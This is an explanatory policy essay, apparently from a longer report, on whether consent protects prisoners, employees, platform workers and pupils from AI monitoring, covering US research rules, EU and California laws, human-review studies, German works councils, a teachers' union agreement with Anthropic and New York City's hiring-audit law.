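Eiger and colleagues had to take more care with an hour-long conversation than Securus took with seven years of calls. An institutional review board approved their study. They asked participants for consent twice, paid them $35 an hour, and let them skip questions or have their words removed afterwards. They excluded people who were still in prison because the researchers could answer their research questions without exposing prisoners to extra risk.

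If a university team with an HHS grant wanted to train Securus's model on the same Texas calls, with the speakers still identifiable, Subpart C would probably apply. Under these US rules, a prisoner's consent is never enough by itself. An IRB that included a prisoner or a prisoner representative would have to review the plan. It could require the team to remove calls with lawyers and withhold its results from guards and parole boards. If a flagged phrase could lead to someone losing phone access, the IRB might well decide that the risk was more than minimal.

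The research rules might not give prisoners or their relatives a say. An IRB can sometimes waive consent when getting it is impracticable, and tracing everyone who spoke on seven years of calls might be. But people with no stake in the product would have examined the risks before the team started work. A company that builds the same model as a commercial service, with its own money, does not need that review. It can also use the model on prisoners straight away, which makes harm more likely than in a study that never reports anyone to the prison.

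### The Council of Europe's recommendation

European governments have agreed on limits that would also apply to a commercial service. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)5*, adopted on 9 October 2024, covers AI in prisons and probation. The Council's *AI in prisons and probation* notes that the recommendation is addressed to the organisation's 46 member states. They include the UK but not the United States, and the recommendation does not bind them.

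None of its limits depends on a prisoner's consent. Prisons should use AI only if it is strictly necessary, and in the way that does the least damage to human rights. A prison that wanted to scan every call would have to explain why it could not scan only the calls of people it already suspected. Systems that use biometric data should avoid "undifferentiated data collection", such as taking a voiceprint from everyone who uses the phone.

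The recommendation also says that prisons and companies should use personal data only for the purpose they collected it for. Training a commercial model on old calls seems to break this rule, but Securus could answer that it recorded the calls and is training the model for the same purpose, security. A purpose that broad would allow almost anything, so the rule works only if prisons define the purpose narrowly, for example as "to investigate a reported threat", which would exclude training.

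A human should be able to review any AI-based decision that affects someone's rights, and there should be an effective way to complain. Independent evaluators should check the systems regularly, including for unintended effects. The companies involved should put community safety and rehabilitation ahead of profit, though this may be difficult for a firm that charges by the minute and so earns more when the system is used more.

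AI should not replace regular face-to-face contact between prisoners and professionals. At a US trade fair, Eiger photographed a booth called AIDA, in which prisoners talk to an AI chatbot instead of a caseworker. A prisoner can decline to enter the booth, but refusing is practical only if the prison still employs caseworkers.

Apart from the lack of legal force, the main weakness is that a prison may judge for itself what is strictly necessary. Serco's managers also thought they needed face scans until a regulator asked for evidence. The newest US federal rule on prison calls, from the FCC, mainly concerns their price and sets no comparable limits on AI.

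### No exit and no rival provider

Prisoners cannot leave, choose another phone company or, in most cases, bargain through a union. By contrast, Meta's employees won some concessions by petitioning against the recording of their work, and the most determined could resign. Parents can vote for a school board. The Orleans Parish Sheriff's Office plans to monitor calls from its jail with AI, according to WRNO's *OPSO To Use AI System At Jail To Monitor Inmates' Communications* (2026), and people held there will have to accept the system or stop phoning. Complaining is also risky when the officers who receive the complaint control access to the phone. One participant in Eiger and colleagues' study thought that officers were more likely to listen to the calls of prisoners they disliked.

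Prison officials sign the contracts, so they have far more influence over suppliers than prisoners do. New York negotiated a price of 1.5 cents a minute with Securus, while Massachusetts pays the same company almost 8 cents. A state that can negotiate such a low price could also forbid Securus to train models on its prisoners' calls. But officials may have little reason to demand this, since they want the monitoring.

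Eiger and colleagues therefore recommend a public comment period before a prison chooses a supplier, and published assessments of each system's effects on privacy. Families and groups such as Worth Rises could use both to speak for prisoners, though some relatives may keep quiet for fear of causing trouble inside the prison. Prisons should also tell people whether and why they blocked a message, which would at least save the sender from paying to send it again.

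Most of the protection will still have to come from limits set outside the prison and from inspectors who can examine the software and its records without the prison's permission. The inspectors would first need to know which prisons use the software, and Securus will not say where it is running its pilot.

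## Which rules protect users whatever they have agreed to?

The Council of Europe's recommended limits on AI in prisons would apply whatever a prisoner had agreed to. Minimum-wage laws already work this way. An employer owes the full minimum even if an employee has signed a contract for less.

Non-waivable rules like these suit institutional compulsion because they remove the reason for applying pressure. An employer has no reason to ask for a signature that changes nothing, so no employee has to stand out by withholding one. Nobody has to judge afterwards how free the employee felt, either, which people in Sommers and Bohns's experiments did badly. But the rules also bind people who would gladly have agreed, so it matters more that lawmakers get them right.

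### Reading emotions at work and school

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act bans AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025 and has no exception for consent. The "optional" stress monitor in Saha's example would therefore be illegal in the EU if it used biometric data such as voice or heart rate, even if every employee wanted it. The employer could not avoid the ban by calling stress a medical matter, because under the European Commission's guidelines the exceptions are narrow and do not cover general monitoring of stress or burnout.

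The ban covers recruitment and probation too. HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* gives other examples from the guidelines. A call centre may not track its agents' emotions through webcams or voice recognition, and a supermarket may not use cameras to check whether its staff are happy. Employers may use such tools for personal training if they keep the data from HR, which keeps the results from the people who decide on pay and promotion.

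The ban in Article 5(1)(f) leaves a large gap for text. The Commission reads it as limited to emotions inferred from biometric data, so the article bars an employer from scoring the mood of an employee's voice but not the mood of their emails.

California's AB 1883, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, does not have this gap. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), employers may not use AI surveillance tools to recognise or predict an employee's emotional state, or to collect neural data (measurements of nervous system activity). The law's definition of a surveillance tool includes tools that collect communications, so tools that collect emails should be covered. These bans apply even if the employee signs a consent form, which in Illinois would make a face scan lawful. In April, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026) argued that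 privacy "should not be a commodity that one is required to exchange" for a job. The law will probably apply from 1 January 2027, the usual date for new California laws according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

Lawmakers narrowed the bill considerably before passing it. The May version of the California Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026) would also have stopped employers from drawing inferences from the way employees walk, or about legally protected activity, which would include organising a union. Under the final text, the ban does not stop employers from using surveillance tools "to ensure safety", and it is unclear whether that permits emotion tracking. The maximum penalty is $500 per violation, whereas the AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a banned use.

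### Data that platforms may not use

The EU's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024), which protects people who get work through apps such as Uber, is stricter about consent than the GDPR. Lawmakers reason in its recitals that platform workers often cannot refuse consent without damaging their relationship with the platform, so platforms should not rely on their consent to process personal data at all.

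Article 7 then lists what platforms may not do with automated monitoring and decision systems:

- process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state
- process data from private conversations, including those with other workers or their representatives
- collect data while the worker is neither working nor offering to work
- predict whether someone will exercise a fundamental right, such as joining a union
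- infer characteristics such as ethnic origin, health, religion or sexual orientation
- identify someone by searching a database of many people's biometric data.

A platform may still compare a driver's selfie with that driver's own stored photo, if data protection law allows it. The list protects freelancers as well as employees and applies from the start of recruitment. Some of it should also be fairly easy to enforce, because an inspector who finds location data from a courier's day off does not need to establish why the platform collected it.

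Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that all but four missed the deadline. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic already complied with parts of the directive. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so a courier in Berlin cannot yet use the list against a platform.

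### Decisions that a human has to make

Banning a system makes little sense if it has a legitimate use but sometimes makes mistakes. Lawmakers have instead given deployers duties, most commonly to involve a human in serious decisions. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing.

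In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million under the GDPR for similar decisions in Europe. Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and the French regulator CNIL says in *Automated decisions* (2026) that no human was involved. The investigation covered 2018 to 2022, Xinhua reports in *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), so drivers waited at least four years for the result. Uber is appealing and told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, as Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

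The GDPR's ban on fully automated decisions has an exception for explicit consent. Under Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive, however, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform driver's account, whatever the driver has agreed to. The driver must get written reasons by the day the decision takes effect.

California's SB 947, also signed on 30 September 2026, takes a similar approach to ordinary employment from 1 July 2027. Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier version, SB 7, in 2025, partly because he thought its notice requirements were unfocused, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act*. Under the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies primarily on one, a human must corroborate the decision. If the human cannot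 do so, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that output. The employer must also give the employee a written notice, and the employee can ask for a description of their own data that the system used.

Suppose software at a California insurer marks a claims clerk as inactive for three hours a day, and the insurer wants to dismiss her. A manager has to check the finding first. If he does not, the clerk can complain to California's Labor Commissioner, who enforces the law along with public prosecutors. In a case against the insurer, the Commissioner or prosecutor only has to show that it used an automated system in the decision. The insurer then has to prove either that it did not mainly rely on the system or that it followed the law. Putting this burden on the insurer is sensible because only the insurer knows how much weight it gave the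 finding.

The law has some large gaps. It covers discipline and dismissal but not ordinary decisions about hiring, shifts or pay, so it might not cover the scores that change call-centre agents' variable pay in Britain. A March version, described in the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026), also covered deactivation, the platform's equivalent of dismissal, but the duties in the final text do not mention it. A union can also waive the law in a collective agreement, if it does so explicitly and the agreement protects employees from algorithmic management. An individual employee cannot waive it, which makes sense because a union is harder to pressure than one employee.

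The AI Act will impose broader duties on deployers of high-risk systems, including software that evaluates workers or students or detects cheating in exams. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to carry it out. Employers must tell employees and their representatives before using such a system at work, and deployers must tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them.

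These duties were due to start in August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published in July, postponed most of them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The postponed duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, but it depends on the postponed definition of a high-risk system, so people may not be able to use it any earlier.

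### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

All these duties assume that a person will notice when the software is wrong. Most of the experiments are discouraging.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with help from a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured the same group in up to 90% of cases. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, similarly found that about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany making hiring or lending decisions were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

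If reviewers of dismissals behaved like this, they would correct few mistakes. Suppose software recommends dismissing 100 employees and is wrong about 20 of them. Reviewers who follow 90% of the wrong recommendations would save two of those 20 jobs, and the other 18 people would be dismissed with a human's approval. The legal scholar Ben Green warned in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such oversight can make a faulty system look legitimate.

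Some evidence, however, suggests that people may not be especially deferential to machines. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023), participants, including 1,345 Dutch civil servants in one experiment, decided which teacher's contract a school should not renew. They followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. But the teacher is still poorly protected if people defer to any official-looking recommendation.

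The AI Act relies on training, which may not be enough. Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who were already trained to use AI. Those given chatbot advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases scored about 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for those given error-free advice. Experience helps more, but even the very experienced radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) assessed only 46% of scans correctly when a supposed AI system was wrong, compared with 82% when it was right. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

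None of these experiments involved managers deciding whether to dismiss someone they knew, and such managers might do better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, analysed 106 experiments and found that humans and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when the human alone was better than the AI, so a reviewer is most useful when they know something the software does not.

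This is why SB 947's wording is worrying. It lets a manager corroborate the system's output with the same data that produced it. If the clerk was inactive on her computer because she was on the phone to customers, the activity log will match the software's finding and the manager can sign. The manager could have found the mistake in a few minutes by asking the clerk or looking at her call records, but the law allows these checks without requiring them. The Platform Work Directive is better here because it entitles drivers to discuss the facts with a human contact who has the authority that role requires.

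Employers could also require reviewers to form a view before they see the score. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. These methods reduced overreliance more than showing people an explanation did, although participants liked the most effective designs least. Reviewers also need protection when they disagree with the system. The European Union protects platforms' human overseers from dismissal and discipline for doing their work. SB 947 forbids retaliation against employees who assert their rights or help to enforce the law, but it does not expressly mention managers who repeatedly overrule the system.

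### Protections built into the model

A developer can also build some protections into the model. A university that buys access to a model for its AI tutor usually writes instructions that students never see. Anthropic and OpenAI have published limits on what such instructions can make their models do.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models lets a business restrict how Claude helps users but not turn Claude against them. Whatever the business instructs, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with and direct them to emergency services if someone's life is at risk. It should not deceive users into thinking they are talking to a human, manipulate them against their interests or help with illegal action against them, such as unlawful discrimination. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by who gives them. A business can give the model a different name and personality,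 but only users can relax the rule against lying to them.

These rules could matter a lot to a student in distress. But they only govern what the model does in a conversation, so they cannot stop the university from reading the transcript afterwards. They also offer little protection to people who never talk to the model. For example, a call-centre agent whose calls the model scores is not a user under either document's definition. Anthropic wants Claude to consider such people's interests, but does not give them the same guarantees.

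Both documents also rely partly on users being able to leave. Anthropic wants Claude to tell users what it cannot help with so that they can seek help elsewhere, but this does not help a prisoner who has only one approved tablet. OpenAI makes some additional commitments to users of its consumer products, such as being transparent about the rules behind the model's behaviour. It encourages business customers to follow these commitments but does not require it, and notes that users can always switch to the consumer products. An employee can use those products at home, but not for work that the employer's system assigns and assesses.

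Anyone with developer access can check some of these protections by writing hostile instructions and seeing whether the model follows them. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) automatically tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' own guidelines, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. Users are much less able to check, because they cannot read the deployer's instructions and may not know which model they are using. Anthropic's constitution does not fully apply to some of the company's specialised models, and a deployer that downloads an open model can train the protections out of it. Developers can also rewrite these documents at any time. A university could help by promising students that it will use a named model and by publishing the instructions it gives that model.

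### Is it paternalistic to ban what people would accept?

An employee who has panic attacks might want her employer's monitor to warn her when her stress is rising. The EU's ban takes that option away, however well she understands the monitoring. The prisoners whom the National Commission interviewed in 1976 could have objected in the same way to being kept out of drug trials.

In her case the loss is fairly small, because the ban restricts her employer and she can still wear her own device and keep the readings to herself. She loses a monitor that her employer would pay for and run. That may matter if she cannot afford her own, but her employer could give her the money to buy one.

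Bans can also give people what they want but cannot get individually. John Stuart Mill made this argument about working hours in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). Factory workers might all prefer a nine-hour day, but each would have a reason to work ten if the others worked nine, so they might need a law to get it. Monitoring can work the same way. Suppose each employee who agrees to monitoring loses 10 points in privacy. Someone who agrees alone gains 15 points in standing with the manager, and someone who refuses alone loses 15. Each employee is then better off agreeing, whether the others refuse (a gain of 5 instead of nothing) or agree (a loss of 10 instead of 15). But when everyone agrees, nobody gains standing, and they are all 10 points worse off than under a ban.

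The philosopher Seana Shiffrin offers a different reply in *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000). A court may refuse to enforce a grossly unfair contract simply because it is unwilling to help the stronger party exploit the weaker one, and it need not think that the weaker party chose badly. Similarly, lawmakers need not doubt a person's judgement to stop an employer from relying on that person's signature.

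Neither reply justifies every ban. If 40 of 100 employees would benefit greatly from a tool and could not get it elsewhere, the majority's privacy would be a weaker reason to forbid it, and it would be worth trying to protect those who decline before banning the tool. New York City allows for such cases by exempting assistive technology from its school ban.

### Relabelling and useful tools

Employers may respond to a ban by changing what they call the system. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* points out that Article 5(1)(f) does not stop a call centre from monitoring its customers' emotions. The agent's voice is on the same call, and even if the software ignores it, a manager could rank agents by how angry their callers sound, which would come close to the emotional score that the law forbids. Deployers are supposed to prevent the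 detection of workers' emotions, but a rule against using customers' emotions to assess agents would be clearer.

Companies can relabel the working relationship too. In German food delivery, many riders work for subcontractors. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) call this a structural problem in *Employees without Employers* and support a ban on subcontracted labour in the sector. The German government is considering requiring platforms to employ riders directly, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). The directive anticipates some of this relabelling by directing courts to look at how people actually work, whatever the contract calls them.

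SB 947 does not define "primarily", so an employer could try a similar manoeuvre by calling the software's score one factor among several and skipping the corroboration. This is riskier because the employer bears the burden of proof. A penalty of $500 per violation may not deter a large company much, but the possibility of punitive damages might.

Industry groups make the opposite complaint, that these laws cover too much. The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) objected that AB 1883 severely restrained safety and management tools such as productivity monitoring. The signed text does not seem to support that objection, since it bans only emotion recognition and the collection of neural data. Supporters scaled down some of the bills to get them passed, according to Merchant's *California just passed the strongest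 AI labor laws in the US* (2026). A camera that detects a lorry driver falling asleep would probably remain legal in both the EU and California, because the AI Act treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion, and California's safety clause should cover the camera.

The banned tools are also of doubtful use. The AI Act's recitals cite serious concerns about the scientific basis for inferring emotions. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett et al., 2019), a review of the research on faces, found that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating. A system that treats scowling as anger would therefore miss most angry employees and flag some who are only concentrating.

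The Farm Bureau's complaint that SB 947 burdens low-risk uses is more reasonable, since even a simple scoring tool could fall under the law. But employers have to corroborate a system's output only when they are about to discipline or dismiss someone mainly because of it. Checking the facts and writing to the employee might take a manager an afternoon, which is a small burden when someone's job depends on it.

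## Can representatives and independent reviewers decide in the user's place?

Lawmakers can ban emotion recognition in every office, but someone closer to the system has to decide whether one insurer should keep recordings of its claims clerks' screens for a week or a year. The clerks cannot practically refuse, and the insurer would be judging its own plan, so the remaining candidates are representatives of the clerks as a group or outsiders with no stake in the software.

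A representative or reviewer deciding for the clerks would need to know what the software does, be independent of the insurer and be able to stop the software. Few existing arrangements meet all three conditions.

### How a German works council bargains over monitoring

German employees can elect a works council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of co-determination over the "introduction and use of technical devices designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance (translation used by the law firm Luther). This means the council can legally approve or block such devices. The Federal Labour Court reads the provision broadly. According to Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?* (2021), a device only has to be suitable for monitoring, so software that logs what named people do will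 usually count even if the employer bought it for another purpose.

Suppose an insurer wants to record employees' screens and score their attention at an office in Cologne. Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, it must inform the works council in good time and hand over the documents the council needs. A works council normally has to show that it needs an outside expert, but if it has to assess AI, the expert is legally presumed necessary and the employer pays.

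The insurer and the works council then try to negotiate a works agreement. It might let the insurer log which files each clerk opens, but drop the attention score and keep the logs out of performance reviews. The agreement binds the insurer directly, and a clerk cannot waive rights under it unless the council agrees, so a manager cannot bring back the attention score just by getting a clerk to accept it "voluntarily".

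If the talks fail, either side can call in a conciliation committee. The insurer and the council appoint equal numbers of members and agree on an independent chair. If they can't agree on one, the labour court appoints the chair. The members first vote without the chair. If they tie and further discussion doesn't settle the matter, the chair votes too. The committee's decision takes the place of an agreement between the two sides.

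The council therefore cannot veto monitoring, because the committee can approve it over the council's objection. But the insurer may not start monitoring until it has the council's agreement or the committee's decision, which gives it a reason to compromise. Courts do enforce this requirement. According to the employers' organisation IOE, a German labour court held that a company had violated its works council's rights by using images of employees to check that they kept their distance during the pandemic.

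The law also limits what the committee can approve. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court struck down a committee decision that let an insurer continuously record the workload of its claims handlers. Constant monitoring of nearly everything they did infringed their personality rights, which the employer and the works council both have a duty to protect.

The right applies to AI only when the employer can use it to monitor staff. In January 2024 a Hamburg court refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer could not see what they did there. A council worried about work quality or job losses has to rely on weaker rights to information and consultation.

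### What a works council cannot sign away

A German employer wanted to test Workday, a personnel management program, with real employee data. Its works agreement allowed it to send certain data to its parent company. PwC's *Compensation for breach of GDPR in case of works agreement* describes one employee's claim that the employer also sent details such as pay, tax numbers, nationality and marital status.

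CMS's *European Court of Justice* explains that German labour courts had largely allowed employers and works councils some flexibility in applying the GDPR. The EU's highest court rejected that flexibility in case C-65/23 on 19 December 2024. LexBlog reports that a works agreement must comply with the GDPR's general principles, including the rules on when an organisation may use personal data, and that courts must be able to review the agreement in full. If the works council in Cologne accepted full screen recording, a clerk could still argue in court that the insurer did not need it.

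In May 2025 the Federal Labour Court awarded the employee €200 of the €3,000 he had asked for. The court treated his loss of control over the data as damage in itself, according to Bird & Bird's *Germany*. It did not have to decide whether the works agreement complied with the GDPR, because the employer had gone beyond what the agreement allowed. An award of €200 will not deter a large employer unless thousands of colleagues also sue.

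The ruling in C-65/23 matters most to employees whose representatives accept a deal that harms them. In a call centre with 400 agents, for example, scoring software might misread the accents of 12. The works council might accept the software in return for more days working from home, which most agents would welcome, without the consent of the 12. The Works Constitution Act requires both sides to prevent discrimination on grounds such as ethnic origin and disability, and C-65/23 lets any of the 12 challenge the agreement. But one of them would have to sue their employer, which is harder than declining a consent form. The council could reduce the problem by asking for error rates by accent before it votes. Reserving a seat for the affected group would help less, because the other members could outvote its representative, as they can outvote the prisoner representative on a US review board.

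### Does representation change how employers use AI?

The most direct evidence comes from case studies. *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* (Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady, 2023) found that worker representatives at telecoms companies in Germany and Norway negotiated limits on how managers could use data from call-centre monitoring. Both countries have unusually strong labour institutions, so the study shows what representation can achieve but doesn't establish what it usually achieves.

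A larger OECD survey covered about 5,300 workers and 2,000 firms in finance and manufacturing. Workers whose employers consulted them about new technology were more positive about AI's effects on their performance and working conditions (Lane, Williams and Broecke, 2023, *The impact of AI on the workplace*). Some of this difference may arise because better employers both consult workers more and treat them better.

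Works councils do not seem to keep technology out of workplaces overall. Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023), in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, found that European workplaces with employee representation were more likely to use advanced technologies such as robots and data analytics. Luther complains that some councils obstruct software on principle and use their rights "solely for the sake of co-determination". That probably happens, and a council can delay a harmless program for months.

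Lack of knowledge may be a more common problem than obstruction. In Austria, an employer must get the works council's consent before using monitoring that affects human dignity, according to Eurofound's *Austria* (2023). Yet an older Eurofound article reports that Austrian councils and employees made limited use of their rights, often because they lacked expertise. Germany's rule on AI experts addresses this lack of expertise.

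The larger gap is that most people have no representative. Fewer than half of private-sector employees in Germany have a works council, and only about one in ten US employees belongs to a union. The legal scholar Marta Otto argues in Wolters Kluwer's *Crossroads of Labour Law and Data Protection* (2026) that individual data rights cannot fill this gap, because data about one worker shapes the standards that software applies to others. A clerk who opts out of the attention score would still have to meet a benchmark based on colleagues who didn't.

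### The teachers' unions and Anthropic

Unions can also negotiate with a developer directly. On 10 November 2026 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and its New York City affiliate announced a binding agreement with Anthropic, which offers US teachers a free version of its Claude models called Claude for Teachers. Anthropic signed the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), which Microsoft had signed in September. The unions founded the Academy, which trains teachers, with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

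The agreement's main term bans training AI models on data from pupils or teachers, including their prompts and uploaded files, with a narrow exception for safety and security. The company may use technical data to improve its products after removing anything that could identify a person, but not to train generative models or profile pupils. Sparks (2026) warns in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* that AI can often re-identify people by combining details, such as an essay about a family holiday and a teacher's note about a divorce.

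Anthropic is bound for two years, after which both sides must renew in writing. The standard covers products designed mainly for education and used under an agreement with a school or district. It does not cover general-purpose products, so a teacher who pastes an essay into an ordinary chatbot account loses the protection. Whether districts must request the standard's terms is unclear. The text makes the terms available to districts that ask for them, but NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (2026) reports that the unions announced that the terms apply automatically to existing district agreements for Claude for Teachers. Anthropic may have agreed to do more than the text requires.

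Under the version that Microsoft signed, a district that has adopted the terms can end its contract over a serious breach that the company fails to fix, and can seek damages. The Academy and the AFT can remove the company from the standard and announce the removal publicly, but must first give it reasonable time to fix the problem. They can go straight to court to prevent serious harm, such as prohibited training. Families have no comparable power. The company must publish plain-language guides for them, but if it does not, the standard rules out any third-party claim. The company can leave the standard with 60 days' notice, but it still may not train on data it already holds.

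Pupils were not formally represented. The parties are the Academy and the company, and the AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, signed Microsoft's version for the Academy. Teachers and pupils both benefit if a developer cannot train on their work, so the unions were probably good advocates on that point. Teachers' and pupils' interests differ on other points. For example, a teacher with 150 essays to mark may want software that flags likely cheating, while a pupil it wrongly flags would want strict limits on it. Under the standard, the Academy will teach educators not to automate discipline, and not to automate grading without human review, but this places no duty on school districts.

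The Academy also depends on funding from the companies it is supposed to police, and expelling Microsoft would mean expelling the largest funder. Microsoft is contributing $12.5 million, OpenAI $10 million and Anthropic $500,000, according to GPS Daily's *Major US teachers union teams up with AI giants*.

Josh Golin of the children's advocacy group Fairplay criticised the Microsoft deal for placing "an unfair burden on schools". He told Common Dreams that legislators should have set standards that state attorneys general and individuals could enforce. He is right that a small district is unlikely to sue Microsoft. Districts that use Claude for Teachers can audit Anthropic's controls once a year, but few will have anyone who knows how. Still, the Microsoft deal protects pupils in schools where no parent would have thought to object. It took months, while Congress has passed nothing comparable.

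### Four kinds of independent review

Independent review does not require the affected people to have a union. What reviewers can do varies widely, as four examples show.

| Review | When it happens | Who does it | Power to stop the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US IRB | Before a study starts, then during riskier studies | A committee with at least one outside member | Yes |
| Impact assessment under Article 27 of the EU's AI Act | Before first use | The deployer | No |
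| New York City bias audit | In the year before use | An auditor hired by the employer or software supplier | No |
| Prison inspection in England and Wales | During use, often without warning | A public inspectorate | No, but a minister must answer urgent warnings in public |

Article 27 requires some deployers of high-risk AI to write down how they will use a system, whom it will affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it and what they will do if things go wrong. They must send the results to a public authority. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It is among the duties postponed to December 2027.

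A state school that buys software to detect cheating in exams would have to carry out the assessment. A private warehouse that scores its workers generally would not, although the GDPR may require it to assess the risks to their data. The school does not have to wait for approval, and the Act only encourages it to involve pupils' representatives or outside experts. A head teacher who takes the assessment seriously will learn from it, but one who does not can still complete the form and start using the software the next day. An IRB could send the plan back and ask how a wrongly accused pupil could appeal.

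Inspectors can see what a form leaves out. Prison inspectors in England and Wales can enter a prison unannounced and speak to prisoners in private. They cannot order changes, but if they issue an urgent notification about a prison, the justice secretary must respond publicly within 28 days. With technical help, an inspector could listen to a sample of calls that an AI system flagged and count how many were innocent.

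### What happened to New York City's audit law

New York City has tried independent audits on a large scale. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer may use the software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit's results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the software.

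The auditor compares selection rates. If the software recommends 40% of men and 24% of women, women's impact ratio is 24/40, or 0.6. The employer must publish that ratio but may keep using the software unless another law forbids it. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the city's rules do not require the employer to provide one. An applicant who wants the job is therefore in much the same position as before, except that they can see the ratio.

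Few candidates could find even the ratio in an audit report. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software, and the rules cover it only if it largely replaces human judgement, for example because its score outweighs every other criterion. Each employer decides for itself whether its software meets that test, and outsiders cannot check the decision. An employer with an embarrassing ratio has a reason to decide that the law does not apply.

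For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people involved in the audits. They report that auditors also struggled with unclear definitions and with getting data from employers and suppliers. They concluded that the law had failed to establish an effective auditing regime.

In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department relied mostly on complaints and had received two. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software, three-quarters did not reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

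The low number of complaints was predictable, since applicants who get no notice rarely know that software ranked them. Instead of relying on the people with the least information, the city could have asked large employers to declare whether they use such software and, if they think the law does not cover it, to explain why. The fines were also small, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, though each day of use counts as a separate violation.

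### Does it matter who pays the reviewer?

New York's rules bar auditors who helped develop the software or have a financial interest in the company. But the employer or supplier still chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor known for harsh reports may get less work.

Research ethics has the same problem, because many IRBs are commercial. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, invented a company and a surgical gel and asked three of these boards to approve a trial. Two rejected the plan as unsafe, but the third approved it, so a company that wanted easy approval would only have needed to find that board.

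Judging by the German conciliation committee, who chooses the reviewer seems to matter more than who pays. The employer pays all of the committee's costs but cannot choose its chair alone. Similarly, the standard that Microsoft signed requires the company to fund, within 12 months, a study of how well its school products work for different groups of pupils, but the Academy or a university picks the researchers, and the company may not edit or delay the findings. New York could let employers keep paying for audits but have the city assign the auditor.

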